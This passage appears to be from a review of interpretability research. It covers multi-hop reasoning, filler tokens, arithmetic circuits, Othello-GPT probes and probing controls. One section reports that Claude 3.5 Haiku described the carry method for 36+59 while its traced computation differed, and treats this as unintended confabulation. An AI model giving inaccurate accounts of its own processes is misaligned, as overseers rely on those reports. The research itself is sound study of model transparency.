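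Others have tried the method on open models. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe software from several groups that builds attribution graphs for small models in the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested the method in GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a later year. Earlier research had found neurons in this model that compare the two years. Many of the transcoder's features made sense, and some responded to the larger numbers in a text. But the most influential feature promoted high years almost regardless of the starting year, and would favour 62 even after 90. The choice of features may explain part of the difference from the earlier research, since Goodfire picked them from a graph of one sentence and the earlier study used many sentences.

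### Memorised shortcuts

The Dallas case shows that a model can join two facts silently, but not how often this happens. Counting correct answers to two-hop questions isn't enough to measure it, because a model can reach some of those answers through shortcuts. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States. A model could get this right without using the year, either because her name often appears near "United States" in the training data or because "United States" commonly follows "the country of".

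Yang and colleagues built a test that tries to exclude both. They kept a question only if its starting point and answer never appeared together in 4.8 billion documents, which stood in for the unpublished training data of commercial models. They excluded questions that a model could answer without seeing the starting point. They scored a model only on questions where it knew both individual facts, and discarded answers in which it wrote down the bridge entity. By their analysis, 85% of the questions in an earlier dataset were open to shortcuts.

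They tested 41 models. The best models joined the facts more than 80% of the time when the bridge entity was a country, but only about 6% when it was a year. Of the 7,232 questions, 166 had a country as the bridge and nearly 7,000 had a year, so an average over all the questions would mostly reflect the ones with years. The activations also represented the bridge entity more often for the types of question that models answered well, which is what we should see if the models were using it to answer.

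The Dallas question would fail this filter because many documents mention both Dallas and Austin. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence of reasoning, and the evidence for a Texas step comes from the interventions.

### Facts that no model could have seen

Another way to rule out shortcuts is to invent the facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) made up 693 triplets, each with a person, their spouse and the spouse's city of birth. In one, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. The two-hop question is where Russ's spouse was born.

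The researchers trained four models on these facts, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. To teach the models to combine two facts, the training data for 450 triplets included both single facts and the two-hop question, answered once with the step written out and once without it. For the other 243 triplets, it included only the single facts, and the researchers used the two-hop questions as the test. Each training question and answer appeared in 30 paraphrases, for a total of 68,580 pairs.

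All the models recalled the single facts, and they did well on the new two-hop questions when they could write down the intermediate step, but no better than chance when they couldn't. The two models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect gave the correct city hardly more probability than a city from another question. The models could recall where Hay was born and that Russ was married to Hay, but they could not combine the two facts without writing the step down.

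Llama 3 8B could answer some of the two-hop questions when both facts about a triplet appeared in the same training document. It could also answer some without training on the facts when the prompt contained them mixed in with ten other triplets. Balesni and colleagues suggest that a shared document lets the model link Russ directly to the city of Showing, which appears a few words after his name. If so, the model may have succeeded partly through a shortcut of the kind they wanted to exclude. When the facts are in the prompt, the model can attend to both and doesn't have to retrieve either from its weights.

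The best evidence that models can join facts learned separately comes from an experiment that combined invented and real facts. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B invented facts about real things, such as that a fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked questions that also required a fact from its original training, such as who created Nadia's favourite programming language. No document had mentioned both Nadia and Scala's creator, Martin Odersky. Over 17 sets of such facts, the model recalled the invented ones more than 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time. It answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions, so it joined the facts in perhaps a third of the cases where it knew both, compared with almost none when both were invented. The difference surprised the researchers, who could not explain it.

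### The order of facts across layers

One possible reason for the failures is that information in a transformer moves only from earlier layers to later ones. To answer a two-hop question in one pass, the model has to find the bridge entity and then use it to look up the second fact. If the fact about Russ's marriage is in layer 10 and Hay's birthplace is in layer 20, the model can find Hay in time to look up the birthplace. If the two facts are swapped, the model doesn't find Hay until layer 20, after the layer with the birthplace has already run. Writing "Hay" solves this because the word then enters at the first layer and passes through every layer again.

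Some evidence suggests that this happens with real facts. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) cites an experiment in which Biran and colleagues copied activations from a later layer back into an earlier one, giving the model another chance to use the information in them. This corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers.

But order cannot fully explain the failures on the invented facts. If facts ended up in random layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order by chance, and the models should have answered about half the questions. Balesni and colleagues also tried to enforce the right order in Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, by training only layers 0–12 on the marriages and only layers 12–24 on the birthplaces. They then trained all the layers on two-hop questions, and ran the whole sequence twice. The model still scored at about chance on new questions.

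They also tried to make the model find the bridge entity early enough. For this they used the logit lens, a way to read an activation in the middle of the network as if it were the final one. It takes the residual stream h at some layer, skips all the remaining layers and applies the last table of weights, U, straight away:

scores = U × rescale(h)

If "Hay" gets the highest score at layer 10, the activation there already encodes the name in roughly the form the model uses for output. The lens needs no training, unlike a probe, but it can miss information stored in another form. Neither method can show that later layers use the information it detects.

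Balesni and colleagues added a penalty during training whenever the logit lens failed to show the bridge entity at layer 10. The penalty fell to zero on the training questions. On new questions, the lens performed at about chance level, so the model had memorised which name to produce for each training question without learning how to find it. Even if the model had learned to find the name, the penalty did not train it to use that name for a second lookup.

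That second part seems to fail often. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises studies in which models retrieved the correct bridge entity but often didn't use it in their higher layers. Balesni and colleagues suggest that "Hay" as the answer to one question and "Hay" as the subject of another may need different activations. A model that learns the two facts separately learns to produce the first form and to read the second, but nothing in training makes the two match. This might explain the failures with invented facts, though they offer it as speculation.

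### Larger models and real facts

Small models can fail to join two facts even when both are in the prompt. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and gave them prompts stating three people's birth years, followed by three sentences such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann". The model then had to complete "Bob was born in the year of". All the models could repeat a directly stated birth year with at least 99% accuracy. On the two-hop version, nearly all scored within five percentage points of the 33% expected from guessing among the three years.

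Only the transformers with 8 billion parameters did better, at about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu put 500 tokens of unrelated text among the sentences. With three options, a model could also reach 50% by ruling out one wrong year and guessing between the other two. These were base models, trained on a trillion tokens of web text with no later training in following instructions or reasoning. Llama 3 8B, which had some success with facts in the prompt, is about the same size but had much more training. Allen-Zhu expects that larger models could learn the skill and recommends including simple two-hop examples early in training.

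Larger models can join real facts without writing a step. Ryan Greenblatt tested them on questions they had to answer immediately, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. (He died at 86, so the answer is radon.) The questions combined facts that rarely appear together, and always giving the most common answer would have scored below 5%. With meaningless extra text to help, Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions. GPT-4, from 2023, answered 10% and 4%. No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions.

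The Gemini scores are somewhat uncertain because Google does not let users switch off the model's written reasoning. Greenblatt started the model's reply for it and counted an answer as wrong if any reasoning came back, but some reasoning may have gone unreported. Scores also depend on the choice of facts. On a set of better-known facts, Claude Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%.

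Newer models can join more facts without writing a step. By late 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached its limit at around four or five hops when some of the facts were fairly obscure, compared with two or three for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Broader tests show a similar trend. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, answering without written reasoning on 43 benchmarks in mathematics, coding and other subjects. GPT-5.5 correctly answered half of the questions that take a person about three minutes, and the length of question that models get right half the time has doubled roughly every year since 2019. Since GPT-4, the equivalent length for models that can write out their reasoning has grown about twice as fast.

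### Filler tokens

The extra text in Greenblatt's test was the numbers from 1 to 300, placed between the question and the answer. Researchers call such text filler tokens. Although it contains nothing about the question, it raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop ones. According to *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, models released before 2024 could not benefit from filler, but it raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 45% to 51% on a set of competition mathematics problems.

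Brauer and colleagues found the same effect in two large models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Because these models are open, the researchers could look at their activations, which outsiders cannot do with Gemini or Claude.

| Task | Model | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hop questions (Greenblatt) | Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% |
| Three-hop questions (Greenblatt) | Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 34% |
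| Two-hop questions (Greenblatt) | Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% |
| Last letter of a state's capital, and similar | DeepSeek V3 | 61% | 70% |
| Sum of two recalled numbers | DeepSeek V3 | 21% | 24% |
| Sum of two recalled numbers | Kimi K2 | 27% | 36% |
| Chain of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% |

Dots, numbers and letters of the alphabet helped about equally as filler, and scrambled sequences helped less. Filler placed before the question did not help, presumably because the model can attend only to earlier text, so nothing it computed over the filler could depend on the question.

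A row of dots can help because the model runs all its layers at each dot, and later positions can use the results. The dots don't add sequential steps, though. Writing "Texas" feeds a result back into the first layer, but a dot is the same input whatever the model has computed. Filler therefore lets the model do more work in parallel, and perhaps gives it more chances to retrieve a fact at an early enough layer.

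The activations fit this account. Brauer and colleagues found that at layer 40 of DeepSeek V3, the answer position gave 15.8% of its attention to the question without filler dots and 3–4% with them, while the dots received 13–18%. The dots attended to the question, so information reached the answer through them. The researchers then used the logit lens on questions such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon (74 + 6). The first number tended to appear at the early dots, the second at later dots and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. In chains of equations, the intermediate values appeared in the same order of layers with and without filler, but were spread over more positions with it. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it.

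To test whether the answer depended on these values, Brauer and colleagues took 500 pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, such as the ages at which two people died. They ran the model on the second question in each pair, but replaced the data stored at the dots, which later positions read through attention, with the data from the run on the first question. The first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates for the second, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The content of the dots therefore affects the answer, but in most cases the replacement did not override the original question, which was still in the prompt.

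The researchers also tried to read the hidden values without knowing what to look for. They applied the logit lens at every layer and every dot, subtracted the average over many questions to remove whatever the dots always contain, and gave the 50 highest-scoring tokens to another language model to interpret. This recovered the intermediate values in 82–94% of cases, depending on the model and task. Because the second model could have solved the questions itself, the researchers repeated the test with the true values removed from its list, and found that its success depended on having them. All these tasks have clear intermediate values that fit into a word or a number, which is the easiest case for the logit lens.

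The method could also show which step failed in some wrong answers. When DeepSeek V3 failed to add two recalled numbers correctly, both numbers were still readable at the dots but their sum never appeared, so the model had retrieved the two facts but failed to combine them.

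## How a model adds two numbers and how it says it does

Addition is a convenient test of a model's own explanations because a model can add two small numbers without writing any steps, researchers can trace much of the calculation, and most people learned the same way of explaining such a sum at school. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, then asked it how it had done so. Its explanation did not match the calculation they had traced.

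### Two paths to 95

The researchers built an attribution graph for the prompt "calc: 36+59=". They then ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 to find out what each feature responded to. Some features responded to the numbers' exact last digits, and others only to their approximate sizes.

These features form two main paths. On one, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. On the other, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95. Any estimate between 90 and 100 gives the same answer.

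The path for the last digit goes through a feature for the pair 6 and 9, much like an entry in a memorised addition table. Such features are necessary because a feature adds up its inputs and switches on above a threshold. Suppose a single feature tried to detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. If p(a, b) is its total input, made up of one part for a and one part for b, then

p(1, 4) + p(2, 3) = p(1, 3) + p(2, 4)

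The feature responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 only if both terms on the left are above the threshold. At least one term on the right must then be above it too, so the feature would also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The model therefore needs an intermediate step, which features for particular pairs of digits provide.

Interventions supported the division into two paths. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path weakened, the features for a sum near 92 stayed mostly active, and the model answered 98. The answer ends in 8, as if the model had added the 9 to itself, but this may be a coincidence, because suppressing the 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected from 6 + 6.

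The model also uses the 6-and-9 feature in texts that contain no written sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it has to predict the year of publication. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the 6-and-9 feature with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. An addition can also be an intermediate step. For (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering "9", but other features activate when there is more to calculate and help turn the 9 into 27.

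### Claude's explanation

When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it said it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens to get 9. They also traced how the model produced 95 in this conversation and found the same features as in the shorter prompt, so being in a conversation had not made it switch to the schoolbook method.

Lindsey and colleagues think that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition through different processes. Its training data contains many explanations of sums, which usually mention carrying, so the model learned to write similar ones. It learned to add because training adjusted its weights to improve its answers, which can produce a method that nobody has described.

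This seems likely, but one conversation can't establish it. Researchers could test it more strongly by training a model in a skill whose details they know and then asking the model about it. The graph is also incomplete, and Claude 3.5 Haiku is only one model, so comparing how other models add is useful.

### Numbers on circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three open models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They found that each represents a number partly as a position on several circles. On a circle with period 10, for example, 6, 16 and 26 are all at the same point, so the position gives the last digit. Adding a straight line for size turns the circles into a kind of helix. The activation for a number a is approximately

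h(a) ≈ C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …]

with a cosine and a sine for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. C is a table of weights that places these nine numbers in the model's much larger activation.

Addition then works like turning the hand of a clock. On the circle with period 10, each step is 36 degrees, so 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. These add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of 5. On the circle with period 100, each step is 3.6 degrees, and the sum lands at 342 degrees, the position of 95. An error of 10 degrees would move the result by almost 3 on this circle, but on the period-10 circle the nearest digit would still be 5. The period-100 circle therefore gives the rough size of the sum and the period-10 circle gives its last digit, much as in Claude.

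To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a sum, then replaced its activation with the one for the original number. This raised the score of the original answer by 8.3. Using only the nine-number helix approximation of that activation raised it by 7.2, compared with 3.1 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. In GPT-J, attention brings the two numbers to the last position, the MLPs of layers 14–18 build the helix for their sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

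The researchers could not isolate the calculation that combines the two helices. They suspect it uses trigonometric identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. The helix for the sum explained less of the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B, by far the most accurate of the three models, so that model may use other methods as well.

A straight line alone would be simpler but not precise enough for addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number representations that accounted for 99.7% of the variation along it. Adding positions on this line gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums below 100, while GPT-J itself got over 80% right.

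### A collection of partial rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had looked at individual neurons in some of the same models and reached a different conclusion. They found that the models use a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of rules that each narrow down the answer, rather than a single algorithm. For 226 − 68, one neuron in Llama 3 8B responds because the result is between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. A rule for results ending in 8 would leave only 158, 168 and 178, and a few more rules could pick out 158.

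About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to a rule people could recognise. Deleting all the neurons for one kind of rule lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. Several kinds of rule supported each answer, so none was essential.

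Nikankin and colleagues found that more rules applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right. But on the problems it got wrong, the rules together gave the right answer slightly less support.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron for sums ending in 5 detects one position on the circle with period 10, so the model could use a set of such neurons to perform the clock method's rotation. But some features in Claude 3.5 Haiku respond to numbers that start with particular digits, which no combination of a few circles describes well. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that a model may use the clock together with other methods.

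### The addition module in Llama

Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, published with the full paper *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), gives the most detailed account of the parts. It describes an addition module in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B. The model uses this module for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. August is month 8, so the module adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February.

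The module works out the sum separately on each circle:

| Circle | 6 | 8 | Sum | Numbers that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 2, 4, 6, … |
| Period 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4, 9, 14, 19, … |
| Period 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 4, 14, 24, 34, … |
| Period 100, read roughly | 6 | 8 | about 14 | say, 11 to 17 |

Only 14 fits all four rows. In exact arithmetic, the first two rows would be redundant, because any number that ends in 4 is even and leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5. But the model's circles are imprecise, and the small ones help separate neighbouring numbers. When Feucht and colleagues deleted the two neurons for odd and even sums, the model gave more probability to numbers next to the right answer.

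They found 28 neurons that perform most of this computation, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. The neurons form groups for periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Deleting all 28 reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while deleting all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%. Each neuron in this model multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs. On the questions about months, days and hours, roughly 17 of the neurons used one factor to read the first number and the other to read the second. Kantamneni and Tegmark's identity requires products of this kind.

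Llama seems to answer the month question by ordinary addition, rather than by moving six steps around the circle with period 12 on which it also represents the months. Probes found this circle at the name of the month, but at the last position, where the model computes the answer, they found it only in layers 22–25, after the addition. When the researchers copied the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied the result of "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, it tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114.

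The last experiment also showed where some errors came from. Llama can fail to say which month is twenty months after October (10 + 20 = 30, and 30 − 24 = 6, which is June). When Llama answered wrongly, copying the result into an ordinary sum still produced the correct total in 63% of cases. The model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the total to a month.

For the steering test, the researchers moved the activation to the position of another sum on each of the relevant circles. If the target was n and the natural radius of a circle was r, they set its two coordinates to

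αr cos(2πn/T) and αr sin(2πn/T)

For "What is four months after March?", changing the sum from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. Such changes shifted the model's probabilities towards the intended answers, but only with α = 10, which made the circles ten times their natural size. Goodfire calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason. The test shows that the circles can control the answer, but not that they do so at their natural size. The deletion and copying experiments are better evidence for that, because they did not enlarge the circles.

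### Is the explanation unfaithful?

None of these studies found the schoolbook method. One could still defend Claude's explanation as a description of the function, not the mechanism. Addition is a function, a rule that gives one result for each pair of numbers, and many mechanisms can compute it. The schoolbook steps show that 95 is correct whichever mechanism the model used. A teacher who asks a pupil how she got an answer often wants this kind of justification.

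But besides justifying the result, Claude's answer described a sequence of steps in the past tense, including carrying a 1. Whether Claude took those steps is a question about its mechanism. Errors might help settle it, but correct answers can't, because every working method gives the same correct answers.

A model that uses the schoolbook method would answer 85 to 36 + 59 if it failed to carry the 1. A model that combines a rough size with a last digit would also answer 85 if its estimate were too low. Both methods can therefore produce answers that are wrong by 10, but a missed carry should cause this error only when the last digits add up to 10 or more, while a bad estimate could cause it on any sum.

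Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether forgotten carries explain GPT-J's addition errors. Of the wrong numbers it gave, 46% were 10 too low and 28% were 10 too high. The answers that were 10 too low were not significantly more likely than other errors to come from sums that required a carry, which counts against forgotten carries as the main cause. The researchers instead suspect the final step, in which GPT-J gives high scores to several numbers 10 apart.

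Longer numbers allow another test. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, had the model Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers. It writes the leftmost digit first, so it has to anticipate carries from columns that it has not reached. They propose that the model estimates a continuous "carry potential":

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

where r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. The correct carry is Φ rounded down. For the first digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the columns to the right add up to 14 and 11, so Φ = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1.

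If the model's estimate of Φ contains random noise, errors should be common when Φ is close to a whole number. With noise of a typical size of 0.1 (an invented figure), the model would carry wrongly 31% of the time at Φ = 0.95 but less than once in a million at Φ = 0.5. Someone who forgets to carry, by contrast, should make that mistake about as often at Φ = 1.5 as at Φ = 1.05. Wen and colleagues found that the model's errors were concentrated near whole numbers, as the noise explanation predicts.

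*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in larger models from 2025, which had to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were "close carries": it carried when a column added up to 9, or failed to carry when it added up to 10. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more often added the numbers as if one had been shifted sideways. Bie and colleagues describe both errors as natural failures of the schoolbook method. A person using that method could carry wrongly after mistaking 9 for 10, but would normally also write 0 instead of 9 in that column. The study classified answers by the first wrong digit, so it doesn't show whether the close carries came from the schoolbook method or from another way of adding.

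The noisy carry does not explain all arithmetic errors. *Close enough?*, a 2026 study of multiplication, found that Wen and colleagues' model fitted the errors worse than a flat line did, perhaps because multiplication combines many partial results.

These studies did not test Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the published interventions on it leave some doubt about which method it uses. Replacing 6 and 9 with 9 and 9 doesn't distinguish the methods, since both pairs require a carry. A pair such as 1 and 2 would be a better test, because the schoolbook method would give 83, with no carry, while the two paths in the graph would give 93, the number ending in 3 that is closest to 92. The best evidence so far is that suppressing the last-digit path left the size estimate mostly intact. On that evidence, Claude's explanation is partly right about the last digit, which does depend on 6 and 9, but probably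 wrong about how it got the tens. Claude would also have given the same explanation if it had carried the 1, so the explanation is very little evidence of which method it used.

People also give explanations of this kind. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people often explain their behaviour with plausible theories about its causes, without observing the process itself, and that some of these explanations are correct by accident. In their best-known experiment, described in *Stranger than Fiction*, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They tended to prefer the rightmost pair but gave reasons other than its position. Psychologists call this confabulation, which means answering a question without access to the answer and without meaning to deceive. Later work is less pessimistic. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking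 experiment tested whether people knew what had caused their decision, not whether they could observe themselves deciding. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* measured how much weight people gave to different features of the options in a series of choices. Participants' own reports of these weights correlated with the measured weights at 0.57 to 0.86 on average, depending on the study, and between a third and a half of participants correctly identified their overall method, two to three times as many as chance would predict. People can therefore know something about how they decide even if they sometimes confabulate, and one wrong explanation from a model doesn't show that all its explanations are confabulated.

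## Recovering an Othello board with probes

Nobody knew in advance what Claude's activations should contain while it added 36 and 59, which made its explanation hard to check. Checking is easier with board games because anyone can work out the true position from the moves. In 2022, researchers trained a small transformer only on lists of Othello moves, then searched its activations for a representation of the board, which it had never been shown.

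Two players play Othello on a board of 64 squares, starting with two black and two white discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore shows which squares have discs but not their current colours, since a disc can change colour many times.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT to continue lists of Othello moves, with one token for each of the 60 squares that start empty. They trained one version on about 140,000 championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model's top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time after training on random games, 5.17% after training on championship games and 93.29% before any training.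 Memorising games can't explain the low error rate after training on random games, because it was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed every training game that opened at C5, one of the four possible first moves.

### How to train a probe

To train a probe for one square, researchers run the model on many games and save the activation x after each move, which in Othello-GPT is a list of 512 numbers. A simple program replays the same moves to find out whether the square is really black, white or empty. The probe then learns to predict this label from the activation:

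scores = Wx

W has three rows of 512 weights, one row for each label, and the probe's answer is the label with the highest score. Training adjusts W but leaves the model unchanged. Li and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of the 64 squares on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest.

This is a linear probe, because each score is a weighted sum. At the best layer of the model trained on random games, linear probes got 20.4% of squares wrong. Nonlinear probes, which add a layer of ReLU units before the scores, got only 1.7% wrong, or about one square per board.

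For comparison, they trained the same probes on a network with random weights. Both kinds of probe got at least 25% of squares wrong. They still did better than always answering "empty", which gives a 53% error, because even a random network preserves some information about which moves it received. But the nonlinear probes' success on Othello-GPT depended on something that network had learned. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT's representation of the board was "nonlinear in an essential way".

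### Mine and yours

A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the difficulty came from the labels. On the same model, linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" were right about 75% of the time, while those for "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" means the colour of the player whose turn it is, reached 99.6%.

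A short calculation shows why the labels matter so much. For an occupied square, let s be 1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let t be 1 if it is Black's turn and −1 if it is White's. The disc is black when s and t are equal. Suppose the activations encode s and t separately. A linear probe for "black" can then only compute

score = αs + βt + γ

The scores for the two black cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), add up to 2γ, as do the scores for the two white cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). So the linear probe can't score both black cases above both white ones, the same difficulty as with XOR. A nonlinear probe can separate them with two units, since ReLU(s + t) + ReLU(−s − t) is 2 for a black disc and 0 for a white one.

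The linear probes' 75% accuracy fits this account. About 47% of squares are empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would be right about 74% of the time.

The model has to predict legal moves for whoever plays next, and the rules are the same for both players, so "mine" and "yours" suit its task better than the black and white labels a spectator would use. Nanda and colleagues warn about projecting human preconceptions onto a model, since a probe tests only for the labels its designer chose. Methods that translate activations into sentences are meant to avoid fixing the labels in advance. "Mine" and "yours" may also be an incomplete description. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, found that they could build the separate linear probes from one shared set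 of patterns for squares, another for colours and a table of weights that combines them.

### Editing the board

Both groups of researchers tested whether Othello-GPT uses the board by changing the activations so that the probe's output was a different board, then checking whether the model's predicted moves were legal on the new board. Li and colleagues adjusted the activation step by step until their nonlinear probe's output changed from, say, a white disc at E6 to a black one. Editing a single layer was not enough. In one example, the next layer restored the original disc, presumably from information the edit had not changed. They therefore repeated the edit at each later layer.

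If the new board had N legal moves, the researchers took the model's N highest-scoring moves and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves that were missing. The average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 if the model had kept predicting moves for the old board. For boards that cannot arise in any legal game, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model could not have memorised moves for these boards, so this result is especially good evidence that the edited activations influence how it chooses moves.

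Linear probes made the edit much simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's direction d for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activation at each layer:

x′ = x + αd

Changing a disc's colour in this way left an average of 0.10 errors, and erasing a disc left 0.02.

### When the probe does the work

A probe can also score well by doing its own calculations. In hindsight, this partly explains the 2022 result, because the nonlinear probe computed the colours by combining "mine" or "yours" with whose turn it was. A sufficiently powerful probe could in principle replay the whole game from an activation that encoded only the moves.

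Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They studied probes that predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. Such labels have no linguistic meaning, so the probe can only recognise each word and memorise its label. They then defined

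selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A nonlinear probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes would have seemed equally informative from their part-of-speech scores alone. Reducing the nonlinear probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and hardly changed its accuracy on parts of speech.

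In an invented Othello example, a researcher gives each possible pair of last two moves a random label of "mine", "yours" or "empty", and trains two probes on both the real and the random labels.

| Probe (invented numbers) | Real square | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98% | 42% | 56 |
| Large nonlinear | 99% | 91% | 8 |

The linear probe can only add up a contribution from each move, so it can't memorise thousands of pairs. Its 98% must come mostly from the activations. The nonlinear probe's 99% could come from either the activations or the probe. As Barez and colleagues point out, low selectivity makes the test inconclusive, so the activations may still contain the information.

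Selectivity also depends on the activations, which complicates comparisons between layers. The same linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which makes random labels easier to memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) criticises control tasks for assuming that accuracy on random labels comes only from the probe. The paper's own method seemed unselective by this measure, though its other tests suggested that the method was selective.

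A control is more useful when it tests for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict whether patching in an activation from a chain of thought will succeed. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position.

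This study measures probe performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The real probes had a higher AUROC than the control probes in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 for Llama and 0.26 for Qwen, so they detected more than position.

### Information that a model does not use

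A model may not use information that is in its activations, as the experiments on counting objects in images showed. Amnesic probing tests this by removing the information and checking whether the model gets worse at its task. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to BERT, a Google model that predicts missing words from the text on both sides.

They first trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech. If the probe reads the property along a direction w of length 1, it can be deleted from an activation h by subtracting the part of h that lies along w:

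h′ = h − (w · h)w

Other directions may still contain the information, so they trained a new probe on what was left, deleted its directions too, and continued until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from the altered activations. Deleting many directions can worsen its predictions regardless of what those directions encode, so they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison.

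In the main experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict and got 94% right before any deletion.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | BERT's accuracy without the property | BERT's accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
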